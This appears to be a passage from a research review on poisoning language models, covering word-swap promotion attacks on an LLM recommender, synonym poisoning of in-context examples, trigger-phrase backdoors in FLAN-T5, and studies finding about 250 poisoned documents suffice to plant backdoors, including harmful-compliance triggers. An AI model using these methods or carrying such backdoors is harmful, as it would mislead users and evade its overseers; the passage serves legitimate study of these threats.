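Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, tested word swaps on a language model that recommends products. The model reads the titles of a customer's past purchases and predicts the next purchase. The attacker wants it to recommend five unpopular items, and can edit those items' titles and add fake customers equal to 2% of the number of real ones. The model attacked was a three-billion-parameter version of Llama, trained on the altered data.

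Zhao, Wang and their co-authors tested word swaps from TextFooler and BERT-ATTACK, both alone and combined with random purchase histories for the fake customers. Their own attack, PUDA, has GPT-4o rewrite the whole title and uses a surrogate recommender to build more realistic histories. The table shows how often target items appeared in the top 50 recommendations.

| Products | No attack | TextFooler | TextFooler and random histories | PUDA |
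|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetics | 0.032% | 0.016% | 0.024% | 0.093% |
| Books | 0% | 0.059% | 0.056% | 0.066% |
| Video games | 0.084% | 0.106% | 0.116% | 0.164% |

Swapping a word made the cosmetics less visible than they were with no attack, and made books and games slightly more visible. All the rates are tiny. The book data has 6,031 customers, so if the rate counts customers, 0.059% is three or four people.

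The study concludes that small edits are not enough to influence such a system. PUDA did better than TextFooler on all three datasets, but it also used better purchase histories. TextFooler's edits also worked better when paired with those histories instead of random ones, so the advantage of rewriting titles is smaller than it appears in the table.

The edits also differ in what a shopper would notice. In the title for an eyebrow pencil, TextFooler replaced the brand name with "color". PUDA kept the brand but added that the pencil was long-wearing and weighed 0.04 ounces, neither of which was in the original.

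This is direct evidence about word swaps in a language model's training data, but the task is ranking products and involves no trigger. The effect was also weak in the other direct test, the TextCloak experiments.

### Word swaps in a prompt

The effect is much larger when the altered texts are examples in a prompt. The attack in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* replaces up to five words per example and keeps the labels. A language model turns its input into a vector at each layer, and the attack searches for synonyms that move these vectors as far as possible, rather than synonyms that change a predicted class. It measures the movement at the layer where the vector moves least, so a good swap has to move the vector at every layer.

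The researchers ran the search on Llama 2 and also tested the altered examples on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Averaged over five classification tasks, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 75.1%. On SST-2, it fell from 95.1% to 81.5%, while Llama 2's fell to 18.5%. GPT-4 may be more robust, or the altered examples may be less effective on a model that wasn't used in the search.

Altering only 10% of the pool of examples lowered Llama 2's accuracy on SST-2 by more than seven points. When GPT-4 paraphrased the altered examples, accuracy rose from 18.5% to 52.1%, well below the 83.1% reached with paraphrased clean examples.

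Some of these attacks may not be clean-label, because the altered examples may no longer fit their labels. The search takes its synonyms from GloVe vectors, which place antonyms close together. The experiments also don't change any weights, so the results don't show how the same texts would affect training. Both GPT models are several generations old.

A language model may also treat synonyms as interchangeable, which would make swaps less useful to a poisoner. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) planted a backdoor in FLAN-T5 with correctly labelled texts that ended in "Give your honest opinion." The backdoor still worked well when "truthful", "sincere" or "candid" replaced "honest", so the model had learned more than the exact wording. If it treats the words of a review in the same way, fewer of the possible swaps will make the review harder to classify.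 But word swaps easily fooled newer language models in the PivotAttack tests, which suggests that models don't always treat synonyms as interchangeable.

### How few documents can plant a backdoor

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

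For every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were too few. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up 0.00016% of its training tokens. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly on their share of the data.

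*The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes a version of the fine-tuning attack in which the poisoned answers contain only a word of agreement, such as "Sure", and no harmful content. It too reports that the success of such attacks often depends on a small number of examples.

None of these attacks searches for word swaps, and they resemble label flipping more than clean-label poisoning. Random tokens are a very unlikely continuation of ordinary text, so training on them pushes the model strongly to learn the trigger from the start, whereas training on a correctly labelled review does not. The figure of 250 documents therefore doesn't indicate how many reworded reviews an attacker would need.

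The finding that the number of poisoned texts matters more than their share of the training set may still carry over to text classifiers. Kallima and the attack by Gupta and Krishna used similar numbers of poisoned texts in the small and large versions of SST-2, although the shares differ by a factor of five to ten. But Gan and colleagues' triggerless attack needed more poisoned texts on AG's News than on the much smaller SST-2.
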